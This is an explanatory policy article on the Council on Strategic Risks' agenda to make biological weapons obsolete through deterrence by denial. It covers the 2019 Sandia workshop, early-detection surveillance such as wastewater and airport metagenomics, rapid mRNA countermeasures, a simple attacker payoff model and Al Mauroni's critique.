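# The Council on Strategic Risks agenda for making biological weapons obsolete

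## What the Council proposed and where the idea came from

The Council on Strategic Risks (CSR) is a nonprofit, non-partisan security policy institute in Washington, DC. Since 2019 it has argued that the United States can make biological weapons obsolete. It reasons that an attacker has little to gain from starting an outbreak if the target country can spot it within days and produce tests, vaccines and drugs against it within weeks. Two former Pentagon officials, Christine Parthemore and Andy Weber, are the idea's main advocates.

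### Biological weapons and the treaty against them

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism, or a toxin from one, that someone spreads on purpose to harm people, animals or crops. Anthrax bacteria, for example, are highly lethal but do not pass from person to person, so an attacker has to expose every victim directly. Smallpox does spread from person to person, and it killed about 30% of the people it infected. In *Pandemic Shows Need for Biological Readiness*, Weber (2021) compared that rate with about 2% for COVID-19 to show how much worse a deliberate release could be.

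The United States ran an offensive biological weapons programme until President Richard Nixon ended it in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Unlike the main nuclear and chemical treaties, it has no verification system. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added one, partly because the Bush administration thought verification was impossible when the same biotechnology has both peaceful and military uses. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2024) argues in *Two Competing Bioweapons Nonproliferation Policies* that this was a mistake. On this view, even poor inspections help because they push a secret programme to move or destroy fragile organisms, and it loses know-how as a result.

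The Soviet Union joined the treaty but expanded its weapons programme. In *Andy Weber on rendering bioweapons obsolete*, an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2021), Weber said the programme at one point had 50 or 60 facilities and 40,000 to 50,000 scientists and engineers. Its factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, dated from the 1980s and could make 300 metric tons of anthrax agent in about eight months in wartime. By comparison, the anthrax letter that reached a US Senate office building in 2001 held less than two grams.

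Neither superpower used biological weapons during the Cold War. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, notes that experts long considered them inefficient, unpredictable and more likely to harm the user than the target. CSR's case therefore relies on the claim that biotechnology has changed this. Weber told Wiblin and Harris that the threat is probably greater now than in Soviet times, because newer tools make it easier to make a pathogen more virulent or more transmissible. Weber also believes that North Korea has an advanced programme and that Russia has kept parts of the Soviet one.

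### Parthemore and Weber

Weber came to the subject through work on the remains of the Soviet programme. As a diplomat in Kazakhstan in the 1990s, Weber followed up a car mechanic's offer of uranium, which led to the removal of about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium to the United States. This was part of the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure or destroy their weapons. Under the same programme, Weber led a secret American visit to Stepnogorsk, and the United States later helped Kazakhstan destroy the factory there. As an assistant secretary of defence from 2009 to 2014, Weber ran the Pentagon office responsible for defence against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and then coordinated US leadership of the international Ebola response for the State Department.

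Parthemore was a senior adviser in the same Pentagon office, which managed more than $3 billion a year. The work there ranged from eliminating Syria's chemical weapons to strengthening biosecurity in partner countries, according to the Center for Climate and Security's *Christine Parthemore Chosen as New CEO of the Council on Strategic Risks* (2020). Parthemore became CSR's chief executive in January 2020. Mallory Stewart, a former assistant secretary of state, now holds that post, according to UNIDIR's profile *Mallory Stewart*.

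These careers help to explain the proposal. Both authors had worked in an office that paid for vaccines and disease surveillance as defence against weapons, and Weber had seen how far a state could go in violating a treaty that had no inspectors. Weber also has a commercial connection to the biotechnology industry, in which the plan calls for heavy public investment. The Hertz Foundation's *Hon. Andy Weber* lists him as an adviser to Ginkgo Bioworks, a synthetic biology company.

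### What "obsolete" means

Controls on materials and knowledge have limited effect because medicine and industry use the same materials and knowledge. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) concludes that policy should concentrate on states' incentives. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening retaliation, while deterrence by denial does so by convincing the attacker that the attack would not achieve its aim. Dissuasion discourages a state or group from developing a weapon at all, by making the weapon harder to produce and emphasizing that difficulty.

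CSR's plan is deterrence by denial. *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons* (Parthemore and Weber, 2021) gives the fullest short statement of it. A monitoring network first detects and sequences an unusual pathogen. Laboratories use the sequence to make diagnostic tests, and manufacturers use it to adapt vaccines and drugs on existing production lines. Protective equipment and stocks of antibiotics cover agents that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax. Exercises with allies then show potential attackers that the system works. Weber also calls for stronger biological and chemical weapons treaties, with severe consequences for countries that violate them.

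Parthemore and Weber want mass-effect attacks to become "so ineffective as to be futile". If their agenda worked, a state could still grow anthrax and an attack could still kill people, but it would no longer produce the mass effect that makes the weapon worth having. This is why Weber's phrase is "obsolete as a weapon of mass destruction". Their model is smallpox, for which the United States holds enough vaccine for every American, so an enemy who released the virus could not count on an unprotected population.

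The definition leaves out a good deal, including attacks like the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and shut a Senate office building. A country could have everything CSR asks for and still suffer such an attack.

Parthemore and Weber write that denial had been implicit in US policy for decades but never formally stated. The US military developed smallpox and anthrax vaccines knowing that the Soviet Union had worked on both diseases as weapons, and between 2011 and 2015 the United States and South Korea held biodefence exercises partly to make North Korea doubt that an attack would be worthwhile. The Pentagon's Chemical and Biological Defense Program (CBDP) exists to help troops keep fighting after an attack. Parthemore and Weber wanted to change that aim and make its preparations good enough to discourage an adversary from developing biological weapons.

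### The 2019 workshop

The collaboration behind the slogan began with a one-day workshop in August 2019, which CSR organised with Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, at Sandia's site in Livermore, California. Singh, Parthemore and Weber (2019) described the workshop in *Making Bioweapons Obsolete*, which was published in early 2020 as COVID-19 was spreading. The agenda gives the date as 27 August, but one passage of the report gives 29 August.

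The list of participants has 33 names, ten of them Sandia staff and three from CSR. Among the others were:

- Jennifer Doudna, the Berkeley biochemist who shared a Nobel Prize the next year for CRISPR gene editing
- Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer and a leading figure in synthetic biology
- Robert Kadlec, then the assistant secretary for preparedness and response at the Department of Health and Human Services
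- Jason Matheny, founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology
- Matthew Hepburn, from the Pentagon's chemical and biological defence office

The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. The report is explicitly not a consensus document, and its contents do not commit the participants, any government agency, or CSR and Sandia as institutions. The organisers make only the closing recommendations in their own name.

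The opening session dealt with the threat and with strategy. Participants thought the danger was growing, because biotechnology was advancing, rivalry between major powers was sharpening and Washington seemed to be paying less attention. Many worried about states more than terrorists. Singh and colleagues compare the two, with "peer competitor" as their term for the rival state:

| | Terrorist group | Peer competitor |
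|---|---|---|
| Aim | Mass casualties | Military or strategic gain |
| Reason to choose biology | Capacity for mass destruction | Stealth, and an unsure response from the victim |
| Likely attack | Airborne agent against a large population | Smaller attack, below the victim's red line, by any of several routes |
| Technical level | Simple to modest | Sophisticated |
| What might deter it | A plausible defence, since there is nothing to retaliate against | Policies, red lines and norms, and a plausible defence |
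| Protection | National stockpile of drugs and vaccines | Deterrence policy, attribution tools, new countermeasures |
| Detection | Air sensors, monitoring of symptoms, public health reporting | Difficult; needs better public health and sensors for a broad range of agents |
| Response | Rapid mass medication, decontamination | Treatment, attribution, a "measured" reply |

The peer-competitor column does not fit well with CSR's definition of obsolete. A defence that prevents mass casualties denies the terrorist group its goal, but the rival state wants a limited attack that the victim may never be sure was an attack. One participant pointed to synthetic opioids such as fentanyl, which come mostly from abroad, travel through the US postal system and kill large numbers of people without provoking much public outcry. Others feared that an enemy would spread a disease during a conventional war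 and let it pass for a natural outbreak. Preventing mass casualties does not remove the motive for attacks like these, and a detection network would have to catch them while they were still small. Participants also disagreed over whether a good defence can deter attacks without attribution, the ability to establish who was responsible.

Doudna and Patrick Boyle of Ginkgo Bioworks opened the session on technology and markets. The group expected that within 10 to 15 years scientists would be able to make any change to a genome. The limit was knowing which changes would produce a given effect. Laboratories worldwide had the editing tools, but few people outside them could make significant use of the tools. Methods of delivering a weapon might also not improve as fast as methods of creating one. The same advances would speed up the design of vaccines and drugs, so some participants feared that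 a campaign against biological weapons could backfire by bringing in regulation that slowed the research that defence depends on.

Kadlec led the session on solutions, much of which concerned medical countermeasures and how to make them in quantity. The US government had already paid for domestic plants, including some for influenza vaccine, but several had since passed to foreign owners or stopped operating. Singh and colleagues call this a "second valley of death", in which a capability exists but nobody pays to maintain it. One proposed remedy was to build government "biofoundries" that do commercial or experimental work in normal times and switch to making countermeasures in an emergency. Many participants were also excited about using AI to find drugs that work against whole families of viruses or bacteria.

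Weber introduced the last session, on how to move forward, where the "moonshot" framing became prominent. The hope was that one ambitious national goal would unite government and industry and justify a large budget. One participant suggested asking what a person going to live on Mars would need to detect, identify and treat any biological danger there. The group also wondered whether people might one day download a drug's specifications and make it locally, and whether that would also spread the means of making weapons. When the report appeared, Weber called for "a moonshot-level, inspirational goal regarding biological threats" in Sandia National Laboratories' *Can the US make bioweapons obsolete?*. Unlike the Apollo programme, which had a deadline and a clear test of success, the workshop report gives no deadline, cost or list of the pathogens the country would have to be able to defeat.

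### Deliberate attacks only, or every pandemic?

The workshop also did not settle what the project was meant to cover. The project's title refers to weapons, but participants also discussed natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. Some liked that breadth because past successes against infectious disease could win support from the public and Congress. One objected that too narrow a focus on public health would let the national security agencies avoid responsibility. The organisers tended to agree. They warned that natural threats tend to dominate such discussions "simply because they are ever-present", and that not every defence against them works against an attack. They recommended that the next workshop deal with man-made threats.

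COVID-19 overtook that plan. CSR and Sandia met again in August 2020 to draw lessons from the pandemic, and the resulting report covered natural and deliberate threats together, according to the release published by YubaNet (2021). By then Weber was promising an end to pandemics as well as biological weapons. The 2021 article urged President Biden to help make COVID-19 "the last pandemic", and Weber told Wiblin and Harris that pandemics are completely preventable.

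A practical argument for the wider goal is that the same sequencing machines and vaccine plants serve both purposes, and natural outbreaks keep them in use even if no attack ever comes. Outbreaks also let a country show that its defences work, which deterrence by denial requires. Still, success at one task would not guarantee success at the other. Ending natural pandemics means catching every dangerous outbreak, including those in countries with few laboratories. Deterring an attack requires only that the attacker expects to fail, but an attacker, unlike a natural virus, can study the defences and choose an agent to get round them.

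### Later documents, fellowships and funding

The main documents after the first workshop report are these:

- **20 October 2020:** proposals to the next administration on biological, climate and nuclear threats, outlined in the Center for Climate and Security's *The Council on Strategic Risks Offers Recommendations for the Next U.S. Administration* (2020).
- **January 2021:** Weber's article on biological readiness.
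- **24 February 2021:** *Critical Steps in Preventing Future Pandemics*, the second report with Sandia.
- **20 July 2021:** a report on building a global pathogen early warning system, which HSToday summarised.
- **23 August 2021:** a briefing on the State Department's role, the Council on Strategic Risks' *Key U.S. Initiatives for Addressing Biological Threats Part 4* (2021).
- **23 September 2021:** Parthemore and Weber's article on deterrence by denial.
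- **18 October 2021:** a call to stop relying on nuclear weapons to deter biological attack, by Parthemore and Weber (2021), in *The US must separate nuclear deterrence from biological weapons*.

CSR also trains people through its Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons Programs, which pays early- and mid-career professionals to do policy research for up to a year, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Biosecurity Resources and Opportunities*. A shorter Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp combines an online course with a few days of in-person meetings. The 2026 round was open to people with at least ten years' experience and gave priority to citizens of NATO countries and four Indo-Pacific partners, according to the listing *Fellowship, Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp (2026)*.

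Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has funded both the fellowships and the policy work. Longterm Wiki's *Council on Strategic Risks* records a first grant of $410,000 in March 2020. That November, Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant that now stands at $2,050,000. A grant of $2,898,350 followed in September 2022, and a three-year grant of $6,530,000, which also covers general operations, followed in November 2024. Two smaller fellowship grants bring the total to about $12.4 million. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who investigated the two 2020 grants for Open Philanthropy, had taken part in the 2019 workshop.

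## Detecting a pathogen early and producing countermeasures in time

CSR's plan depends on completing a series of technical steps before a pathogen spreads too far. Before laboratories can start developing a test or vaccine, someone has to collect a sample containing the pathogen, read its genetic sequence, notice that it doesn't belong there and work out how dangerous it is. A vaccine then has to pass trials and be manufactured and distributed before it protects anyone.

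The early steps matter so much because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, a warning that comes 21 days sooner comes seven doublings sooner, when there are 128 times fewer cases. Officials might then respond to 1,000 cases instead of 128,000. This assumes that growth is steady and that officials act as quickly on the early warning as on the late one. They may well be slower, because an early warning is usually based on weaker evidence.

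### Collecting the right samples

CSR described the detection network it wanted in *Toward a Global Pathogen Early Warning System*, its report of July 2021. The work came out of CSR's Alliance to End Biological Threats, according to Jacobs' *Global pathogen early warning system critical, report says*. The team's complaint, as HSToday summarised it, was that many existing systems wait for reports that arrive weeks or longer after doctors have diagnosed patients. Countries also share data late, or in formats that don't fit together. The team wanted the network to cover:

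- large areas where people are heavily exposed to emerging diseases and where animal diseases often cross into humans
- hospitals with significant laboratory capacity
- busy transport hubs
- countries whose laboratories hold especially dangerous pathogens

Bill Beaver, a CSR fellow and co-author, said metagenomic sequencing was making a "layered system" possible, meaning one that combines several kinds of detection. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed such a system for the Pentagon. Cheap panels would test many people for suspected agents, and the military could update the panels as intelligence came in. Another layer would use sequencing to look for any pathogen in wastewater and in high-risk people such as front-line troops.

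CSR's list consists of places an outbreak is likely to start in or pass through. In the National Academies' *Forecasting, Surveillance, and Early Warning*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch likewise argues that a detection system doesn't have to represent the whole population but must be able to oversample high-risk areas.

As a second illustration, suppose 0.1% of a city of a million people, or 1,000 people, are infected, and the city tests residents at random with a perfect test. The chance that 1,000 tests all miss the infection is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one detection is about 63%. With 3,000 tests, it rises to 95%. To have the same 95% chance of detecting the outbreak when only 100 people are infected, the city would need about 30,000 tests.

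Wastewater sampling avoids part of this problem because one sample pools material from a whole district. Parthemore and Weber want wastewater sequenced continuously on ships, at military bases and around major cities. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero et al., 2026) reports that monitoring in Houston picked up measles before doctors reported any cases, and that a research coalition called CASPER detected a single measles case in Cook County, Illinois. The paper also notes that one sewer network may serve hundreds of thousands of people, so officials can't tell from a positive sample where to go. It is unclear how well the method works for pathogens that people shed in faeces only at low levels or intermittently.

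The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also collects samples at airports, including nasal swabs from arriving travellers who volunteer and wastewater from aircraft. It tried sampling the air at four US airports with Ginkgo Bioworks' biosecurity unit and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) describes the results from October 2023 to August 2024. The air samples tracked influenza A fairly well, and the share that tested positive had a correlation of 0.86 with national clinical data and 0.73 with travellers' swabs. There was no significant correlation for the COVID-19 virus. It was present in 98.3% of the air samples, so detecting it gave little indication of whether infections were rising.

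Weber's long-term solution to the sampling problem is to test nearly everyone almost daily. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he imagined people breathing into a tube each morning while brushing their teeth. The device would detect whether they had a virus, identify it, and send the result to a public health system through their phone. Combined, these results would form a "weather map" of infectious disease. Weber said that sequencing could already check a patient with a respiratory illness for 300 pathogens, plus unknown ones, within 24 hours, and that such tools would eventually reach the home.

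That would remove the sampling problem in any country that could afford it, but false alarms would become a problem. If 100 million people tested themselves daily and the device wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would produce 100,000 false alarms a day. Wiblin also pointed out that an attacker could release a disease in a poor country where nobody has the devices. Weber replied that rich countries should pay for detection everywhere. There is some precedent for this. According to Parthemore and Weber, Pentagon-funded work with partner countries helped to identify the first COVID-19 case outside China.

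### Recognising something new

Most tests can find only what their designers chose to look for. They rely on PCR, a technique that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough of it to detect. Adalja and colleagues compare three ways of sequencing a sample:

| Method | What it can find | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR-based (amplicon) sequencing | Pathogens the laboratory has prepared for | Most sensitive and fastest | Misses anything new or unexpected |
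| Hybrid capture | A broad panel of known pathogens | Monitors many known threats at once | Someone has to define the panel in advance |
| Shotgun metagenomics | In principle, any pathogen | Can reveal an unknown threat | Costs more and typically takes at least several days |

CSR's plan depends on metagenomics because an attacker might use a pathogen that isn't on any list. Asimov Press' *Defense-Forward Biosecurity* explains that after the machine has read everything in the sample, software removes the irrelevant sequences and compares the rest with libraries of known viruses, bacteria and disease-causing genes. A sample can contain millions of harmless organisms, so JPEO-CBRND, the Pentagon office that develops biological defence equipment, likens the job to finding a needle in a haystack. Cooke's *Preparing for the unknown* points out that there are many millions of virus species and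 that scientists have yet to describe most of them. A sequence that matches nothing in the library is therefore weak evidence of an attack. The evidence would be much stronger if the same sequence appeared in several cities and grew more common each week.

By mid-2026 this kind of monitoring existed, but mostly as pilots and small programmes. Adalja and colleagues found that most US programmes look for expected diseases such as measles and influenza, generally by PCR, and that only a small subset can detect novel threats. At its peak the CDC-funded network had about 1,500 sampling sites and covered roughly 45% of the population, but its funding has since fallen. The airport programme was still running in late 2026, and the CDC updated its *Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance Data* (2025) that October. In *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*, Matus and Harrison (2026) describe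 a metagenomic wastewater programme that their company, Biobot, ran in the United States during the 2026 World Cup.

England's PRISM programme grew out of four years of testing sewage for polio. According to UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026), it is designed to detect a wide range of pathogens, and its next phase has £3 million from a government security fund.

A larger American system is technically feasible. American companies provide more than half of the world's sequencing capacity, according to rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*. A state-funded project in Houston can run metagenomic tests on wastewater for as little as $500 a sample. Adalja and colleagues calculate that if other places could match that price, sampling 1,000 sewer networks twice a week would cost about $52 million a year. The CDC has proposed a national system called Biothreat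 Radar, meant to return results within 24 hours. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm proposes modeling it on the National Weather Service, which covered the country with radars and published the raw data.

### Deciding whether the alarm is real

In 2025, a contractor routinely sequencing wastewater from American cities found fragments of the COVID-19 virus's spike protein alongside genetic material that looked synthetic. Just before a holiday weekend, the contractor told public health leaders that it could not rule out something malicious. Experts needed several days to establish that the material was a contaminant from the sequencing laboratory. *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, attributes the delay to the lack of an agreed procedure for assessing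 such a signal. In a real outbreak that doubled every three days, the same delay would have lost much of the lead time gained by early detection.

The interpretation of a detection depends on where the pathogen is found. The Johns Hopkins analysts note that anthrax bacteria are to be expected in wastewater from Uvalde, Texas, because they occur naturally there, whereas a detection of Nipah virus in Nashville would probably be a laboratory error. They would retest before acting on the Nipah result. Retesting is sensible, but it has to be fast, because the first sign of an attack could also be a pathogen found where it does not naturally occur.

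Even a correct wastewater result can mislead, because it shows that a virus is present but not whether people are ill. In 2024 several American sites suddenly detected H5 influenza in their wastewater, and health departments spent heavily on investigations. The virus had come from milk-processing plants and the washing of farm vehicles, not from infected people. Adalja and colleagues, who work at the same centre, reasonably count the H5N1 detections as a success because they gave early notice of the spread through dairy herds.

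Investigators can also learn little from a sequence about how severe a new disease will be or how fast it will spread. They need data from patients for that, and the Johns Hopkins analysts want hospitals to report unusual cases back to the people who run the wastewater monitoring.

The United States has had a discouraging experience with such alarms. The National Academies' *Strategies for Effective Improvements to the BioWatch System* (2018) describes BioWatch, a national network that has checked the air for biological agents since 2003. Local staff collect the filters by hand and take them to a laboratory, which runs PCR tests for a set of target pathogens. If two rounds of tests are positive, the laboratory declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result". This shows that a target's genetic material was on the filter, but not that the organism was alive or that anyone released it. State and local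 officials lost trust in the programme because of false positives, and the Johns Hopkins analysts see early signs of the same pattern in metagenomics.

AI may help sort the signals. Singh and colleagues report that participants in CSR's 2019 workshop suggested using it to tell natural outbreaks from hostile ones. According to the Pandora Report's *25 Years After 9/11* (2026), a prize challenge that closed in October 2026 offered up to $999,990 for AI methods that identify biological threats in complex environmental data. Better software would search the data faster and could rank signals by how worrying they are. People would still have to rerun suspect samples, look for sick people and decide what to do.

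### Anthrax

BioWatch is built to detect attacks like an airborne anthrax release, but most of the reasoning about early warning doesn't apply to them. The release itself exposes all the victims, so there is no growing outbreak to cut short and the 128-fold advantage disappears. Designing a new vaccine after the release would take far too long, however good the platform.

Antibiotics can save people who have inhaled the spores if they start taking them soon enough. Parthemore and Weber therefore ask for antibiotics and protective equipment placed in advance, rehearsed plans for using them quickly, and widespread vaccination before any attack. They think a large release could otherwise kill millions. Sequencing can help by identifying the strain, but the number of deaths depends on how quickly a city can hand out pills, which is more a matter of stockpiles and local planning than of biotechnology.

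### From sequence to vaccine

COVID-19 is the best available test of the second half of the chain. Parthemore and Weber's article and Weber's interview give these times:

| Step | When it happened |
|---|---|
| Chinese laboratory posts the virus's sequence | 11 January 2020 |
| Moderna designs a prototype mRNA vaccine | Within days |
| South Korean developers produce a diagnostic test | Two weeks |
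| Vaccine candidate leaves for clinical trials | Just over a month |
| Discovery, testing and approval of a vaccine | About 11 months |

Weber told Wiblin and Harris that the vaccine was already in trials after a little over a month. The article says more accurately that the candidate had been sent for trials by then, since the first volunteer didn't receive a dose until mid-March.

The quick steps needed little more than the pathogen's genetic sequence. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions for the body's cells to make one of the pathogen's proteins, which trains the immune system. For a new disease, the manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps the rest of the process. Wiblin and Harris compare this to printing a new book on the same press. The Pentagon had paid for vaccine platforms of this kind because Soviet work on bioengineering meant that American troops might face a new pathogen.

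Testing whether the vaccine was safe and effective took the most time. Weber expects development to go faster next time because no mRNA vaccine had completed large human trials before 2020. He talks of having a countermeasure within days, "or a month at the most". The COVID-19 response supports that timeline for producing a candidate vaccine, but not a tested one. Regulators can learn a good deal about the shared ingredients from experience with the mRNA platform, but they still need volunteers and time to find out whether a new vaccine protects against a new disease.

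If cases doubled every three days, 100 cases would become about 100,000 even in a month, so other measures have to slow the outbreak until the vaccine is ready. For the armed forces, Parthemore and Weber list monitoring people who may have been exposed, giving them existing preventive drugs and keeping personnel on base. The nearest equivalent for civilians is mass testing, so South Korea's two-week test matters as much to CSR's case as Moderna's vaccine. The United States had many of the same capabilities, but Parthemore and Weber write that Washington "stumbled in its first attempt to use them".

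Five recommendations came out of CSR and Sandia's August 2020 workshop, whose participants were then leading parts of the American response. The Council on Strategic Risks and Sandia National Laboratories' *Critical steps in preventing future pandemics* (2021) lists them:

- keep up the cooperation between government, industry and universities
- detect threats earlier
- create and distribute countermeasures even faster
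- build a domestic biotechnology industry that can respond to an outbreak, and keep it healthy
- improve coordination and reserve capacity, which might make a major government reorganisation unnecessary

The fourth recommendation returns to the "second valley of death", the concern among participants at the 2019 workshop about manufacturing plants that nobody pays to maintain. Participants also warned that a plant on American soil may depend on foreign suppliers for its raw materials. Weber, who hoped new technology would reduce the problem, said one company was building a unit about the size of a laboratory glove box that could make millions of vaccine doses in days, and people might one day receive vaccine patches by post. Even small factories would still need orders between emergencies to stay open.

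The mRNA platform has since lost much of its government support in the United States. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines don't protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. This is a serious loss for CSR's plan, because adapting a platform in weeks requires staff, production lines and trial data that are already in place. A country maintains these through projects against other diseases.

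AI could also speed up the design of countermeasures, though drugs would gain more than vaccines. Designing the COVID-19 vaccine took days, so better design tools would have saved very little of the 11 months. The search for a drug that works is slow and often fails. According to Mattoon's *Event Summary*, Akhila Kosaraju described at a CSR event in September 2022 how the company Phare Bio uses AI to discover antibiotics against drug-resistant bacteria. A broad-spectrum antibiotic or antiviral that had already passed its trials would be more useful in the first month of an outbreak than any vaccine, because doctors could give it at once.

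### Getting people to accept it

The last step is persuading people to take the vaccine or drug. Speakers at another CSR event that month called vaccine hesitancy a serious obstacle in the response to COVID-19 and said a government can't "surge" trust when it needs it. The armed forces can order their members to be vaccinated, as the Pentagon did in August 2021, but civilians have to be convinced.

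An attacker could also increase vaccine refusal. Participants in the 2019 workshop expected that a state might spread disinformation before, during and after a biological attack to confuse the public about the safety of vaccines, especially new ones designed for an unfamiliar agent. A vaccine developed quickly against an unfamiliar disease would be an easy target, because its short trials would give many people good reason to question its safety.

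## Convincing an attacker that an attack would fail

Early detection and fast vaccines would save lives even if no enemy knew about them. To deter an attack, they also have to change what the enemy expects to gain from it. Parthemore and Weber argued in September 2021 that they could. Their case comes down to three claims:

1. Technology now allows the United States to stop a biological attack from causing mass damage.
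2. The United States can show potential attackers that it is able to do this.
3. An attacker who sees that a mass attack would fail won't attempt one.

The Council bases its claim about technology on the sequencing, tests and vaccines of the COVID-19 response. It blames the poor American results largely on politics.

To make the defences visible, the Council on Strategic Risks wants the Pentagon to write deterrence into its strategies and into the mission of the Chemical and Biological Defense Program. It also wants more exercises like Able Response, an earlier series with South Korea, to rehearse detecting an outbreak, developing a test and delivering countermeasures. Stating the strategy openly might lead other allies to adopt the same approach. But the Council says denial will be credible only if Americans and their leaders are united against biological threats. By its count, COVID-19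 had killed more than 650,000 Americans in under two years, so the pandemic response, the most public demonstration of American biodefence, had probably encouraged adversaries.

The claim that attackers would give up if they expected an attack to fail has the least support. The Soviet Union kept producing vast quantities of pathogens despite the American smallpox and anthrax vaccines, and Weber still believes that North Korea has an advanced programme despite Able Response. These cases don't refute the idea, because the defences were partial and Washington never formally stated the strategy. But the article gives no example of a government that abandoned a biological weapon because of another country's defences.

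### What the attacker expects to gain

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much denial has to achieve. Suppose the attacker's expected gain is

pV − C − qR

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is the value of success, C is the cost of making and using the weapon, q is the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker, and R is the harm the punishment does. Let V = 100, C = 10 and qR = 20.

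- If p = 0.5, the gain is 50 − 10 − 20 = +20, and the attack is worth attempting.
- If p = 0.2, the gain is 20 − 10 − 20 = −10, and it isn't.

The attacker breaks even at a 30% chance of success, so defences have to push the attacker's estimate below that, but they don't have to defeat every attack.

| Strategy | Main term it changes |
|---|---|
| Deterrence by denial | Lowers p |
| Deterrence by punishment | Raises R |
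| Attribution | Raises q |
| Dissuasion | Raises C, and lowers p if the weapon may not work |

An attacker decides whether to go ahead based on their own estimate of p, the chance of success. If good defences have cut the real chance to 0.2 but the attacker still believes it is 0.5, the attack goes ahead, and people may die in it even if it fails. A secret defence therefore protects people without deterring anyone. But publishing every detail shows the attacker which agents the defences don't cover.

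A state with a stockpile has already paid most of C. If C is zero, the same attacker breaks even at p = 0.2, so stopping a state from using a weapon takes better defences than stopping it from starting a programme.

The calculation also assumes that an attacker weighs the chance of success before acting. According to Singh and colleagues, some participants in CSR's 2019 workshop doubted this, because a desperate attacker might use a biological weapon whether or not it was likely to have a mass effect. An apocalyptic group might also value success far more than a government would. If V were 1,000, even a 5% chance of success would give a gain of +20.

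### Nuclear threats and attribution

Parthemore and Weber still see a role for punishment. In discussing anthrax, they count on the risk of retaliation as well as the denial of catastrophic effects. But they want the United States to stop using nuclear weapons to deter biological attacks, a practice they consider risky and less likely to work than denial. In 2021 they hoped President Biden would declare that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter and, if necessary, answer nuclear attacks. But in November 2024 the European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* still listed the United States, with Britain, France and Russia, among the countries that reserve the right to use nuclear weapons to deter non-nuclear strategic attacks.

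A nuclear threat is hard to carry out if nobody knows who started the outbreak. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond nuclear deterrence* makes this objection and suggests resilience instead, since a country can strengthen its defences without knowing who might attack. An attacker may also doubt that any president would answer a disease with a nuclear strike, and a threat that nobody believes adds little to R. If some attackers do believe the threat, though, dropping it could weaken deterrence. If doing so cuts qR from 20 to 10, the attacker who faced a loss of 10 at p = 0.2 now breaks even, and better defences or other penalties would have to restore that loss.

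Participants in the 2019 workshop disagreed about the importance of attribution, which means identifying who carried out an attack. Some thought that a fast, effective response could deter attacks without it, because the attacker would fail to achieve its political aims. Others considered it critical, especially against states and groups acting for them, and thought that impressive attribution tools would discourage attacks. A third view was that money for attribution might do more good in threat reduction.

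The value of attribution depends on how good the defences are. An attacker who is sure of staying hidden has q = 0, and at p = 0.2 its expected gain rises from −10 to +10. Denial alone would then deter the attacker only if it pushed p below 0.1. Attribution matters even more against the limited, disguised attack that the workshop expected from a rival state, because such an attack doesn't depend on mass casualties. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report much of which covers detection and response, gives attribution its own chapter and treats it as a form of deterrence.

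### Mauroni: too many agents and too many cities

Two weeks after the article appeared, Al Mauroni, then director of the US Air Force Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies, replied in the same magazine. He argued in *Addressing Biocrises After COVID-19* (Mauroni, 2021) that the United States could never convince an adversary that any biological attack would fail, because there are too many possible weapons and hundreds of unprotected cities. A federal list of dangerous agents and toxins has 67 entries, and the CDC prioritizes about 20 in preparing for bioterrorism. Yet the country had approved vaccines against only two of the top ten biological warfare agents. Detection was limited to "detect to treat", meaning that a warning came 24 to 48 hours after the release, when people had already breathed in the agent.

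Mauroni also rejected two of Parthemore and Weber's examples of denial strategies, Able Response and Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme. He considered both to be efforts to reduce casualties. He concluded that punishment must remain the main deterrent, as it had been since the Second World War, and that it can work against terrorist leaders as well as states.

The number of agents is the most serious of these problems, because the attacker chooses which one to use. If defences cut p to 0.2 for nine agents but leave a tenth at 0.5, the attacker picks the tenth and still expects to gain 20. CSR's answer is platform technology, which removes the need for a finished vaccine against each agent but not the wait for trials. Another answer, which Parthemore and Weber's article doesn't give, is that switching to an unfamiliar agent is expensive. If switching raises C from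 10 to 35, the expected gain at p = 0.5 falls to −5.

The late warning is less damaging to CSR's case. Preventing mass casualties doesn't require preventing every exposure, since prompt antibiotics can still save people who have inhaled anthrax. For a contagious disease, a warning after 48 hours would be very early. Mauroni's test is also stricter than the payoff calculation requires, since a high risk of failure can deter an attacker even without certainty.

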